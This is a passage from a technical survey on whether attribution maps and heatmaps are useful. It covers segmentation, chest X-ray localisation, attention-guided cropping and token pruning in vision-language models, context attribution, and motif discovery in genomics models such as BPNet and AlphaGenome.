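SAM3, the newest version of the Segment Anything Model, accepts words, so a user can ask it for every cushion in a picture. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *TAG* that its mistakes are mostly in naming objects. In one picture it outlined a cushion almost perfectly, with an IoU of 93.2%, but called it a pillow. Correcting only the names raised its mIoU on ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, by 47.2 points. They therefore left SAM3 unchanged and trained a small add-on, using only image labels, to recognise which classes are present. The add-on raised the score on ADE20K from 37.5% to 52.7%,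 and on aerial photographs from 27.6% to 61.4%. The best segmenters trained on hand-drawn outlines still scored higher, at 61.2% and 69.7%.

For photographs, the most effective substitute for new hand-drawn outlines is a model already trained on a large number of existing ones. Image labels are still useful for naming the objects, but this doesn't require an attribution map.

### Lesions on chest X-rays

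Outlines are more expensive in medicine because only specialists can draw them, and many lesions have no clear edge for a general-purpose segmenter to follow. A heatmap that marked the lesion would save radiologists a lot of work. Doctors could also check the heatmap as an explanation, so studies of chest X-rays often use its overlap with a radiologist's outline to test the explanation as well.

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022). According to *Solving the 'black box'*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, it tested seven methods on three network architectures, with an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination, on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them located the findings less well than a radiologist did. The gap was widest for findings that were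 small or had complicated shapes.

In newer work, maps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether the highest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline, which is easier than matching the outline. Across 520 findings, the point fell inside 57.5% of the time with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point succeeded 88.8% of the time. On X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, the convolutional network's rate was 32.7%.

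The averages hide large differences between findings. The same network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time in X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models related to CLIP and found, as Saporta and colleagues had, that maps were reasonable for large, well-defined findings and much worse for small or diffuse ones. But an enlarged heart is also in nearly the same place in every patient, so a map could hit it without using any information from the particular X-ray.

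*Beyond Diagnosis* found a similar weakness in language models that gave the coordinates of a finding without an attribution map. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position and poorly on those that can appear anywhere. GPT-5 (2025) was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a specialised network and 80.1% for radiologists.

### Average templates and two radiologists

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested directly whether maps do more than mark the usual place. Their audit, accepted at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026, covers four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. They compared the models' heatmaps with regions marked by radiologists on three public datasets and an additional set of patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2 had the best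 overlap, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models.

The audit also used control maps, anatomical templates that show where a finding lies on average. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps") that the models' maps were no more accurate than these templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed image-dependent localisation only on atypical cases, where the finding was far from its average position.

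A template is nearly right on typical cases by definition, so a good map would look much like it. The result on those cases therefore doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. Atypical cases are more informative, but the template by definition fits them poorly, so beating it shows only that a map moves with the finding, not that it lands in the right place. A developer learns more by reporting typical and atypical cases separately, since an average over both mostly measures how well the model has learned anatomy.

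Two radiologists then judged the heatmaps in a study of 124 cases. The New Indian Express reports that they rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, the reverse of the ranking by overlap. The researchers suggest that radiologists also want to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends, so a broader map can be more useful than a tight one.

IoU penalises such breadth. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels. A 100-pixel map that includes 60 of them has an IoU of 60/140 = 0.43. A 300-pixel map that includes the whole lesion has a lower IoU, 100/300 = 0.33, although a doctor who examined the highlighted area would see the entire lesion.

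The reversal could reflect individual taste, since there were only two readers. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), in contrast, found that overlap scores correlated significantly with radiologists' ratings. The two findings could both be true, because overlap may separate good maps from bad ones when they are equally broad, yet rank two models wrongly when one consistently produces broader maps.

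Radiologists don't fully agree with each other either. In *CheXthought* (2026), the regions that two readers marked on the same X-ray had a mean IoU of 0.60. Agreement was no higher among senior staff (median 0.60) than among doctors in their second year of training (median 0.63). A map with an IoU of 0.6 may therefore be about as close to one expert's region as another expert's would be.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the radiology model, argues that IoU is the wrong measure for attention maps because a model can attend to the right place without tracing the lesion's edge. It instead reports a hit rate, which was 90.2% for chest X-rays. The objection to IoU is fair, but a hit rate needs a control even more than IoU does, because a template can also hit large findings in fixed positions. The report adds that the map changes when the user asks about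 rib fractures instead of a collapsed lung, but a set of templates, one for each finding, would also change.

### Does overlap show that a map is faithful?

Overlap with an expert's outline measures a map's plausibility, so a low score may only mean that the map correctly shows the model relying on something else, such as the hospital's tag. A high score is also ambiguous, because an anatomical template can score high without using the model.

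The Hyderabad audit shows how hard overlap is to interpret. Its principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told The New Indian Express that localisation got worse when the team removed the diagnostic information, so the models may make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. If so, the map shows where such a disease usually appears, not what led the model to diagnose it. A more innocent explanation is that naming the disease tells the model what to look for, which would probably help a radiologist find a lesion too.

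Finding out which part of the image the answer depends on requires changing the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this for several medical vision-language models in *Attention Without Grounding*. They hid small patches of each X-ray and recorded which ones changed the prediction, so they could compare the heatmaps with those patches as well as with the radiologists' regions. The heatmaps did poorly even on plausibility. They overlapped with the true region no more than with the same region shifted elsewhere or with a random one, and no method put more than 22% of its total score inside the radiologists' outline. The comparison with the shifted region is more informative than the 22% figure, because that percentage would be high for a tiny lesion but very low for one that fills half the lung.

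Heatmaps from *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, show why a miss needs this kind of follow-up. Experts graded 116 of them and found 54.3% clinically acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease completely, mostly because they marked pacemaker leads and other hardware. These maps are useless as outlines of the disease, but they might still describe the model correctly, since patients with such devices are often seriously ill and the model could have learned to treat the hardware as a sign of urgency. Its urgency ratings agreed only weakly with a radiologist's (0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so it may well have been using poor evidence. Alternatively, the maps may have marked the leads merely because they are bright, as happened with the watermarks on the cats and dogs. Editing the leads out of those X-rays and running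 the model again would help show which explanation is right, without anyone having to outline the disease.

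## Can maps tell a program what to crop, keep or discard?

A map can replace a hand-drawn outline only if it covers the whole object. Selecting part of an input is usually less demanding. A program that crops a photograph needs only a rough location, and one that discards part of its input can still work if it keeps some parts it doesn't need.

### A second look at small details

Many vision-language models shrink a picture before they process it. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many of the studies below, resizes pictures to 336 × 336 pixels and divides them into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, which it passes to a language model as 576 image tokens. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.7% when the writing filled at least 5% of the picture but 39.4% when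 it filled less than 0.5%. When they gave the model an enlarged crop around the writing as well as the full picture, using the dataset's answer boxes to place the crop, its score on the smallest writing rose to 70.0%.

The model might have failed to find the writing, or found it and failed to read it. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's attention inside the answer box with its average in same-sized boxes elsewhere in the picture. In most layers of all four models they examined, attention was higher inside the answer box and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so the models often attended to the right place but misread the writing.

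Their method, ViCrop, uses this attention to make the crop automatically:

1. Give the model the picture and the question, and record the attention from the start of the answer to each patch.
2. Do the same with a generic request to describe the image, and divide the first map by the second.
3. Slide windows of several sizes over the result, find the best position for each size, and choose the window whose total stands out most from those of its neighbouring positions.
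4. Cut that window out of the original picture, enlarge it, and run the model again with both pictures.

The division in step 2 gives low scores to patches that attract attention whatever the question. A patch with attention of 0.04 in both runs scores 1, while a patch with 0.01 for the question and 0.002 for the description scores 5. One variant skips the second run and multiplies the attention by its gradient, ignoring negative values. Another uses only the gradient with respect to the pixels. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in per cent. V* is a set of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs.

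| Crop chosen by | TextVQA | V* |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Relative attention | 55.2 | 62.3 |
| Attention times gradient | 56.1 | 57.1 |
| Pixel gradient | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| SAM (a general segmenter) | 49.4 | – |
| YOLO (an object detector) | 48.8 | – |
| CLIP (matches pictures to words) | 48.6 | – |

The large gain on V* came only when the researchers also cut each photograph into blocks, made a map for each block and joined the maps together. Without this step, relative attention reached only 47.6%, presumably because many of the objects had vanished when the model shrank the photograph. On GQA, where most objects are large, the crops made almost no difference (61.0% against 60.5%).

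### Does the crop need a faithful map?

Outside tools are a useful comparison, but a crop of the same size from the wrong place is a stricter control. In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) found that such crops added at most 1.6 percentage points on V*, or three questions. The gain therefore depends on the crop's location, not just on giving the model a second picture.

Much of the benefit of cropping seems to come from getting the model to use information it already has, rather than from supplying finer detail. Enlarging a crop of the already shrunken picture adds no information, yet across 32 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, it recovered a median of 85% of the gain from cropping the same region of the original. Even without a crop, artificially raising the model's attention to the right region added 2.6 to 6.3 points on V*.

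The same researchers used a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to compare several maps on V*. They always cropped a window half as wide and half as high as the picture, and counted how often it contained every object the question was about.

| Map that placed the window | Window contains the objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | – | 61.3% |
| Random position | 28.2% | not reported |
| ViCrop, default layer | 48.7% | 63.9% |
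| HiDe (a later attention method) | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Entropy gradient | 74.9% | 67.5% |
| ViCrop, best layer | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Attention times entropy gradient | 83.2% | 73.8% |

ViCrop's two rows differ only in whether the program reads attention from layer 17 or layer 19 of the network. With the default layer and crop size, ViCrop raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 1.0 point. With the best of the 29 to 42 settings tried on each benchmark, it raised it by about 13 points. The larger gain is inflated because the settings were chosen on the test questions. But layer 19 was the best on all three benchmarks, so it may suit this model in general.

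The entropy gradient comes from *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026), which measures how strongly each image token affects the model's uncertainty about its answer. When Wu, Yu and Latecki replaced the uncertainty with a random combination of the model's outputs, the resulting map worked just as well for choosing crops. So a cropping program needs a map that peaks in roughly the right place, not a faithful account of why the model prefers one answer to another. The gradient of almost any output may provide such a map, as long as it passes through the trained network together with the question.

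The model's answers depend on these regions. A deletion test on V* used a model already adjusted with InCue, which steers attention towards the mapped region instead of cropping the image. Hiding the tokens that covered the objects, about 4 of the 576, lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 37.7%. Hiding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed no correct answers.

Other successors to ViCrop address its practical limits. ViCrop can enlarge only one region, so it helps little with counting or with relations between distant objects. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* can select several regions. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) builds its map only from attention heads (the parallel units within a layer) whose attention is compact and affects the prediction. *LookWise* (2026) also decides whether to crop at all, because even an accurate crop can lead the model to a wrong answer. In one of its examples,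 the model is asked what a road sign prohibits. The correct answer is "speeding", but after a crop around the words "SLOW DOWN", the model answers "slow down".

### Discarding image tokens

Image tokens often far outnumber the words in a prompt, and each one uses memory and computing time, so many programs discard most of them. FastV, an early and much-copied method, keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the prompt after the model's second layer. Evaluating FastV is close to running an insertion test, except that it measures accuracy on a task rather than the model's score for its own answer. If attention were a good attribution map, FastV should easily beat keeping tokens at random.

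It often doesn't. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on LLaVA-1.5 over eight benchmarks. The table shows the share of the full model's performance that each method retained.

| Method | 144 of 576 tokens kept | 64 of 576 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging neighbouring tokens | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| Random choice | 95.0% | 89.1% |
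| SparseVLM (attention from relevant words) | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV with a quota for each part of the picture | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV reversed (keeps the lowest attention) | 70.8% | 61.8% |

The main reason is position bias. FastV mostly keeps tokens from the end of the sequence, which is the bottom of the picture, whatever is there. Giving each part of the picture a quota removed much of the disadvantage. Attention is still of some use, since keeping the least-attended tokens did far worse than any other option. But part of that gap may come from the same bias, if the least-attended tokens are crowded into another part of the picture.

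Selectors that consider where the tokens lie in the picture can do much better than FastV. One such selector, *S²Prune* (2026), kept 86.8% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's performance over four benchmarks with 80 of 729 tokens, against 74.0% for FastV. A much simpler alternative is to shrink the picture first. When Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, cutting the number of tokens by 75%, Qwen2-VL-7B kept 91.0% of its performance, against 82.7% to 84.9% with four token-reduction methods, including FastV. Charts were a partial exception. At a reduction of 89%, the model scored 24.8% on chart questions with shrunken pictures and 48.4% with VisionZip, which selects tokens by the attention inside the image encoder.

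Liao and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks contain too many questions that a model can answer from a blurry picture. This would explain why random choice looks so good. With each of the four methods, the model correctly answered about half of the questions it had got wrong with the shrunken picture. That comparison is biased against shrinking, which by definition scores zero on these questions, but it shows that selected tokens can preserve details that a smaller picture loses.

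Whether random choice beats FastV also depends on the model and on how the scores are averaged. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that random choice beat FastV on LLaVA-1.5 by 52.3 to 47.9 when each kept a third of the tokens. About 60% of that gap came from one benchmark with questions in Chinese. On the newer InternVL3-8B, FastV was slightly behind random choice when keeping a third of the tokens and slightly ahead when keeping a ninth (62.3 for FastV, 60.7 for random choice). *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B with 10% of the tokens kept. Random choice beat FastV by 79.1 to 72.4 when every question counted equally, but FastV was ahead by 57.7 to 55.9 when the results from three groups of questions were combined. DivPrune, which ignores attention and picks tokens that differ as much as possible from each other, beat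 both methods on both measures.

DivPrune's success suggests a limit of any method that scores tokens one at a time. If two neighbouring patches show the same word, both may deserve a high score, but once a program has kept one, the other adds almost nothing. A patch showing a different word may then be more useful. A program that keeps the highest-scoring tokens can therefore end up with a poor set, even if every score is perfectly faithful.

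Very different sets of tokens can also work about equally well. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared selection by attention with selection by diversity on LLaVA-1.5. When each method kept 64 of 576 tokens, accuracy differed by at most about 3 points on four benchmarks, although the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets was only 0.18 to 0.26. Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.06, so the methods agree more than chance but still keep mostly different tokens. Attention rankings also shifted when the researchers added mild noise or changed the colour of the padding around the picture, which should have little effect on a sound measure of importance.

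The choice of tokens matters more when a question is about one specific thing, because attention from the words is then more informative. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if a named object was in a picture. The full model scored 86.5%. With 22% of the tokens, SparseVLM scored 81.3%, FastV 76.3% and random choice 75.2%. When the task was to draw a box around a named object, every method lost more than three quarters of the full model's performance. *Nüwa* (2026) also finds that simple baselines often match advanced methods on general questions, and that averaging neighbours is the best of the tested methods for locating objects, probably because it partly preserves the layout.

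The layer matters too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured a token's information by removing all the other image tokens at a given layer, and then removing that one as well:

information of token k = p(correct answer | token k and the text) − p(correct answer | the text alone)

In LLaVA-1.5, this quantity varied widely between tokens in the early layers. On general questions, it was close to zero for all of them by about layer 16, and the researchers could discard every image token there without loss. No map can beat random choice at that depth, because all the image tokens are equally dispensable.

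Discarding the 75% of tokens with the least information at layer 10 saved computation and improved performance over the full model by 27.8% on one benchmark and 6.1% on another. But the formula uses the correct answer, so the selection favours tokens that push the model towards it. The result shows how much a perfect selector might gain, but does not provide a method that could be deployed.

### Choosing tokens with an actual attribution method

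FastV uses raw attention, which is weak evidence of what a model relied on, so its failures don't show that a better map would fail. In *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective*, Lei, Gu and colleagues (2025) ranked tokens by multiplying attention by its gradient, discarding negative values and accumulating the result over all layers. Three models retained 98.1% to 99.5% of their performance on pictures with the top half of the tokens, and 94.7% to 97.8% with the top quarter.

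They also replaced the gradient weighting with a plain average over attention heads. With half of the tokens kept, the gradient version did better on all three models, for example 99.3% against 96.3% for Qwen2-VL across pictures and videos. This is some of the best evidence that a better attribution method selects tokens better. However, the main comparisons don't include random selection, which would probably also do well with half of the tokens.

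The map exists only after the model has produced its answer from the full picture, so using it to discard tokens saves no computation. Lei and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict the map from attention in the model's first layer. When these predictions determined which tokens to keep, LLaVA-OneVision retained 97.4% of its performance with half the tokens and 92.1% with a quarter. With DART, which removes near-duplicate tokens, it retained 95.0% and 87.5%.

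SGL runs a small vision-language model first and uses its attention to choose tokens for a large one. *Disagree to Prune* (2026) reports that SGL kept 90.3% of the full score with 10% of the tokens, against 70.0% for the next best of the older methods and 48.2% for FastV. On scanned documents it scored 93.0%, close to the full model's 95.5%. Its map describes the small model, so it can't be faithful to the large one in the usual sense. The method works because the two models need much the same parts of the picture to answer the same question.

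### Pruning a text

A language model that answers from documents may use only a few sentences of them. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates which ones. It keeps the model's original response R fixed and computes how probable R would be if parts of the context were missing. Like LIME, it tries random masks and fits a linear function to the results, by minimising

average of (log(p / (1 − p)) − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

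Here p is the probability of the whole response under a given mask, zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps sentence i and 0 if not, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. The last term sets most scores to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. This also means that about 32 masks are enough, even for a context with hundreds of sentences.

Removing one sentence at a time would miss some of the evidence. If two sentences state the same date, the model can still answer when either one is missing, so both would score zero. Random masks sometimes remove both, and the resulting drop in p raises both scores.

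To prune the context, the program answers the question once, keeps only the highest-scoring sentences and answers again. This improved Llama-3-8B's answers on two standard question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The scores must be faithful to serve their main purpose, showing where a statement came from, but faithfulness can make pruning worse. If a misleading sentence caused a wrong first answer, faithful scores will rank that sentence first, and the second answer will repeat the mistake. A natural baseline is to keep the sentences most similar to the question, which requires no first answer and no masks.

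An earlier method, AMPLIFY (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023), added attributions to the prompt instead of using them to remove text. It identified the most important words in a few example questions and inserted a sentence naming them as clues to the correct answer. Krishna and colleagues reported accuracy gains of about 10% to 25% on a range of reasoning tasks with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The attributions came from a much smaller model, such as GPT-2, because computing gradients for the large models was impractical. So, as with SGL, the map didn't have to be faithful to the model that used it. The method is mainly of historical interest now that models write out long chains of reasoning without such hints.

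### Pruning networks, mixing pictures and editing sketches

Attribution can also be used to select parts of a network. Yeom and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning by Explaining*, ran LRP on a set of reference images, added up the relevance that reached each filter, and removed the filters with the least. This is a deletion test on the network itself, so it succeeds only if the network can do without the low-relevance filters. Relevance scores clearly beat older criteria, such as the size of the weights, when there was little data and no retraining afterwards. With retraining, the advantage mostly disappeared, since the remaining filters could learn to make up for a poor choice.

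Data augmentation can use maps too. CutMix (Yun and colleagues, 2019) pastes a random rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If the rectangle comes from a picture of a bird but contains only sky, the mixed label still includes "bird". SaliencyMix (Uddin and colleagues, 2020) therefore cuts the rectangle around the most salient point. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 23.68% without mixing, 21.40% with random rectangles and 21.26% with salient ones, so mixing reduced the error by 2.28 percentage points and the map by only another 0.14. The map doesn't need to be faithful to the classifier, because SaliencyMix gets it from a separate program that finds what stands out in a picture without using the classifier.

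With sketches, the natural unit is the stroke. In *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) developed a stroke-level attribution map that works with existing models without retraining them. Turning strokes into pixels normally blocks the gradient, so they found a way to carry it back to whole strokes or parts of strokes. They applied the maps to retrieving photographs from sketches, generating pictures, assisting people as they draw, and attacking sketch classifiers. An attack succeeds only if changing the chosen strokes changes the model's output, so it tests the map's faithfulness directly. A drawing assistant, however, has to identify strokes that a person would also want to change, and a map could do that well while describing the model poorly.

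## Do maps recover real structure when they feed scientific analysis?

A program that crops pictures can use a map that highlights the right region for the wrong reasons. But a scientist can learn about cells or brains from a map only if the model depends on something real and the map shows what that is. Genomics is a good field for testing both conditions, because researchers can change the DNA that a map highlights and measure the result.

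Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA at short patterns of bases called motifs. Biologists know the core motifs of many factors, but they know much less about how the surrounding bases or other nearby motifs affect binding.

### From DNA to motifs

The founding example is BPNet, a convolutional network from *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021). It reads 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind along them. The data covered 147,974 regions in mouse embryonic stem cells. On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats,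 so the main maps explain only the shape of the binding profile.

They scored each base with DeepLIFT, which passes the output back through the network as LRP does, but in terms of differences from a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) had tested DeepLIFT and other methods on artificial DNA with planted motifs. Scores from gradient times input and guided backpropagation times input jumped once a match reached a certain strength, then differed little between good matches and better ones. Scores from the other methods rose more gradually.

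The result is a row of scores for every region. A second program, TF-MoDISco, turns these rows into a list of motifs. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a long procedure, of which these are the main steps:

1. Add up the scores in a short sliding window, and keep the windows whose totals are unlikely to be noise. Shuffled DNA can show what noise looks like.
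2. Cut out the highest-scoring windows with a margin on each side. These pieces are called seqlets.
3. Compare the seqlets with each other, sliding one along the other to find the best alignment.
4. Cluster the seqlets, line up those in each cluster, and average their scores position by position. Each average is a motif.
5. Trim the motifs, cluster again, split or merge doubtful clusters, and break up any with fewer than 30 seqlets.

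The comparison in step 3 needs care because the scores of a single seqlet are noisy. Shrikumar and colleagues give this example:

a = (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1)

b = (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0)

c = (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1)

Row a agrees with b at one position and with c at six, yet its correlation with b is higher (0.98 against 0.87) because one large value dominates the calculation. TF-MoDISco instead takes the smaller of the two absolute values at each position, makes it negative if the signs differ, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the larger absolute values. This gives a similarity to a of 4/11 for b and 7/11 for c.

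SpRAy clusters whole heatmaps, so it can find a shortcut only if the shortcut stays in roughly the same place across images. TF-MoDISco cuts out and aligns the high-attribution segments before clustering them, so it can find a motif anywhere in the sequence.

### What BPNet's maps contained

TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in BPNet's scores. Eighteen were suspiciously long, at more than 40 bases. Most of these came from retrotransposons, virus-like sequences with many near-identical copies in the genome. A program that looks for frequent sequences would report the whole copy as a pattern, but the averaged scores highlighted only the short parts that affected the predicted binding.

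The other 33 included many close variants, so Avsec and colleagues chose 11 for further study. Some were well known, such as the joint motif of Oct4 and Sox2, where the high-scoring bases were the ones that the proteins touch in a crystal structure of Sox2 with a close relative of Oct4. Others belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, two factors that were not in the training data, and new binding experiments confirmed these motifs. Five models trained on different parts of the data gave largely the same motifs.

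The researchers then located 241,005 occurrences of the 11 motifs. In an earlier experiment, scientists had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became less accessible. BPNet's top-ranked occurrences matched these places better than those found by MEME and HOMER, two standard programs that search for over-represented sequences.

To study spacing, they inserted one motif into random DNA, recorded the model's predicted binding, then added a second motif at various distances and computed how much the prediction rose. A Sox2 motif within about 35 bases strongly increased the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif had no effect on the predicted binding of Sox2. The joint Oct4–Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of other factors from as far as 150 bases away.

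The most surprising rule was that Nanog's predicted binding rose and fell with the distance to the next motif, with a period of about 10.5 bases. This is one turn of the double helix, so Nanog may bind best when the two motifs are on the same side of the DNA. The first sign of this rule was in the attribution scores, where A and T bases around Nanog motifs contributed at regular intervals. The base frequencies did not show this pattern.

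Nanog motifs in the genome also tended to be multiples of 10.5 bases apart. That evidence is partly circular, because a motif counted only if BPNet gave it a high score. If BPNet had wrongly learned to give higher scores to motifs with this spacing, those motifs would have been more likely to count. The binding measurements are harder to dismiss. On average, Nanog bound more strongly where the motifs had this spacing.

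### Editing the real DNA

Avsec and colleagues then chose one region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif and used CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other. They measured binding in three independently edited cell lines for each change.

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif (TTG to AGG) | lost at the motif | almost lost nearby, reduced at the Nanog motif |
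| Nanog motif (TGA to GGC) | no noticeable change | lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. The one-way dependence of Nanog on Sox2 is the most convincing, because a list of motifs alone would not have suggested it.

The experiment covered only one region, though, and it tested the model's predictions more directly than the attribution scores. It also destroyed motifs without moving them. A direct test of the 10.5-base rule would insert or delete a few bases between two motifs and check whether Nanog binding falls and then recovers as the distance completes another turn of the DNA helix.

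### Removing what no DNA sequence can show

Gradient maps of DNA have a source of noise that gradient maps of pictures don't. A network receives each base as four numbers, one for each letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to 1, but a gradient also measures how the output would change if all four rose together, which is impossible in DNA. Neither training nor accuracy tests constrain how the network responds to such inputs.

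Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position:

corrected gradient for letter a = Gₐ − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) / 4

Suppose the sequence has an A at some position, and the gradients for A, C, G and T are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient times input gives the A a score of 0.9. The correction subtracts the average gradient, 0.6, which leaves 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so the score falls to 0.3. The difference between A and any other letter, which matters for a mutation, is still 0.4.

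The larger the angle between the gradient and the space of inputs that add up to 1, the more of the gradient points toward impossible inputs. In this example the angle is about 74°. In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, it was above 60° at about 5–15% of positions and above 30° at about 20–40%.

They tested the correction on artificial sequences with planted motifs, training each type of network 50 times. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs, whether the maps came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or expected gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several baselines). On real DNA, the change in individual maps was often subtle, but they rarely looked worse.

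The correct map for real DNA is unknown, so they used the average map of 50 networks instead. A map that moves closer to that average has become more typical, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than moving closer to the correct map would be. The correction is still easy to justify, because the part it removes is irrelevant to any real sequence.

Even after this correction, the gradient isn't fully valid, because it describes a tiny shift from A towards C, and no DNA molecule has a base that is 99% A and 1% C.

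### Mutating every base in a simulation

A program can avoid this problem by replacing each base in turn with each of the other three, running the model after each change and recording how the output changes. Geneticists call this *in silico* mutagenesis. It is a form of occlusion in which every altered input is a possible DNA sequence. Majdandzic and colleagues note that it needs no gradient correction.

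*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) interprets its model mainly by mutating bases and comparing the predictions. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, reads a million bases and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement on human cells, including gene expression and DNA accessibility. Predicting the effect of one mutation takes less than a second. Testing all three substitutions at every base would take three million runs, or about 35 days at one second each, so researchers scan short stretches instead.

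One such scan concerned a mutation, found in a type of leukaemia, that replaces a C with ACG and raises the activity of the cancer gene *TAL1*, 7,500 bases away. In the normal sequence, no simulated change within 40 bases of the site affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the scan revealed a new motif for the factor MYB, which laboratory work had already identified as the cause. It also revealed a motif similar to those of the ETS family of factors, but nobody yet knows that motif's role.

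For single changes, simulated mutation is faithful to the model by construction, so any disagreement with laboratory results must come from the model or the measurements. The disagreement can be large. In reporter experiments, which mutate short real sequences and measure their activity, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.57 with AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions and 0.65 with a combination of many of its outputs. For 17,675 natural variants that affect gene expression, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50 when direction was included, but only 0.10 for size alone. A map from this model is therefore a better guide to whether a base raises or lowers expression than to the size of its effect.

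Changing one base at a time can also miss a motif if another copy nearby compensates for the change. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome*, published in August 2026, instead removes whole motifs and compares the predicted effects with experiments in cells lacking the factor CEBPB. Only some of the results agreed. The paper attributes the mismatches partly to the missing protein affecting the entire genome, not just one motif. This is plausible, but it also makes such experiments a weaker test than editing the motif itself.

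Researchers still use attribution scores alongside simulated mutation. *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* combines SHAP scores, simulated mutation and TF-MoDISco. In *ChromBPNet*, a model related to BPNet that predicts accessibility, TF-MoDISco found 26 to 114 motifs per analysis, depending on the cell line, the type of experiment and the model output that the scores explained. Grouping similar motifs left 41 to 60 per cell line.

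A motif missing from such a list may be one that the model never learned. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (July 2026) compared a model trained on base-by-base data with a coarser one, and found 23 groups of motifs that were significantly more common in the finer model's maps. The comparison used 1,082 sequences on which the finer model predicted better, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere. A motif may also be missing for a biological reason. In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, a binding model found the Nanog motif but an accessibility model did not, perhaps because Nanog does little to open up the DNA.

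### Reading brain activity from a model's weights

Brain researchers have long trained classifiers to tell from a scan what a person is doing, and then treated the weights as a map of brain activity. *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis*, from 2012, describes this interpretation, in which a positive weight means a location is more active during the first task and a negative weight means it is less active. But as the two-electrode example showed, a location can get a large weight merely because it helps cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

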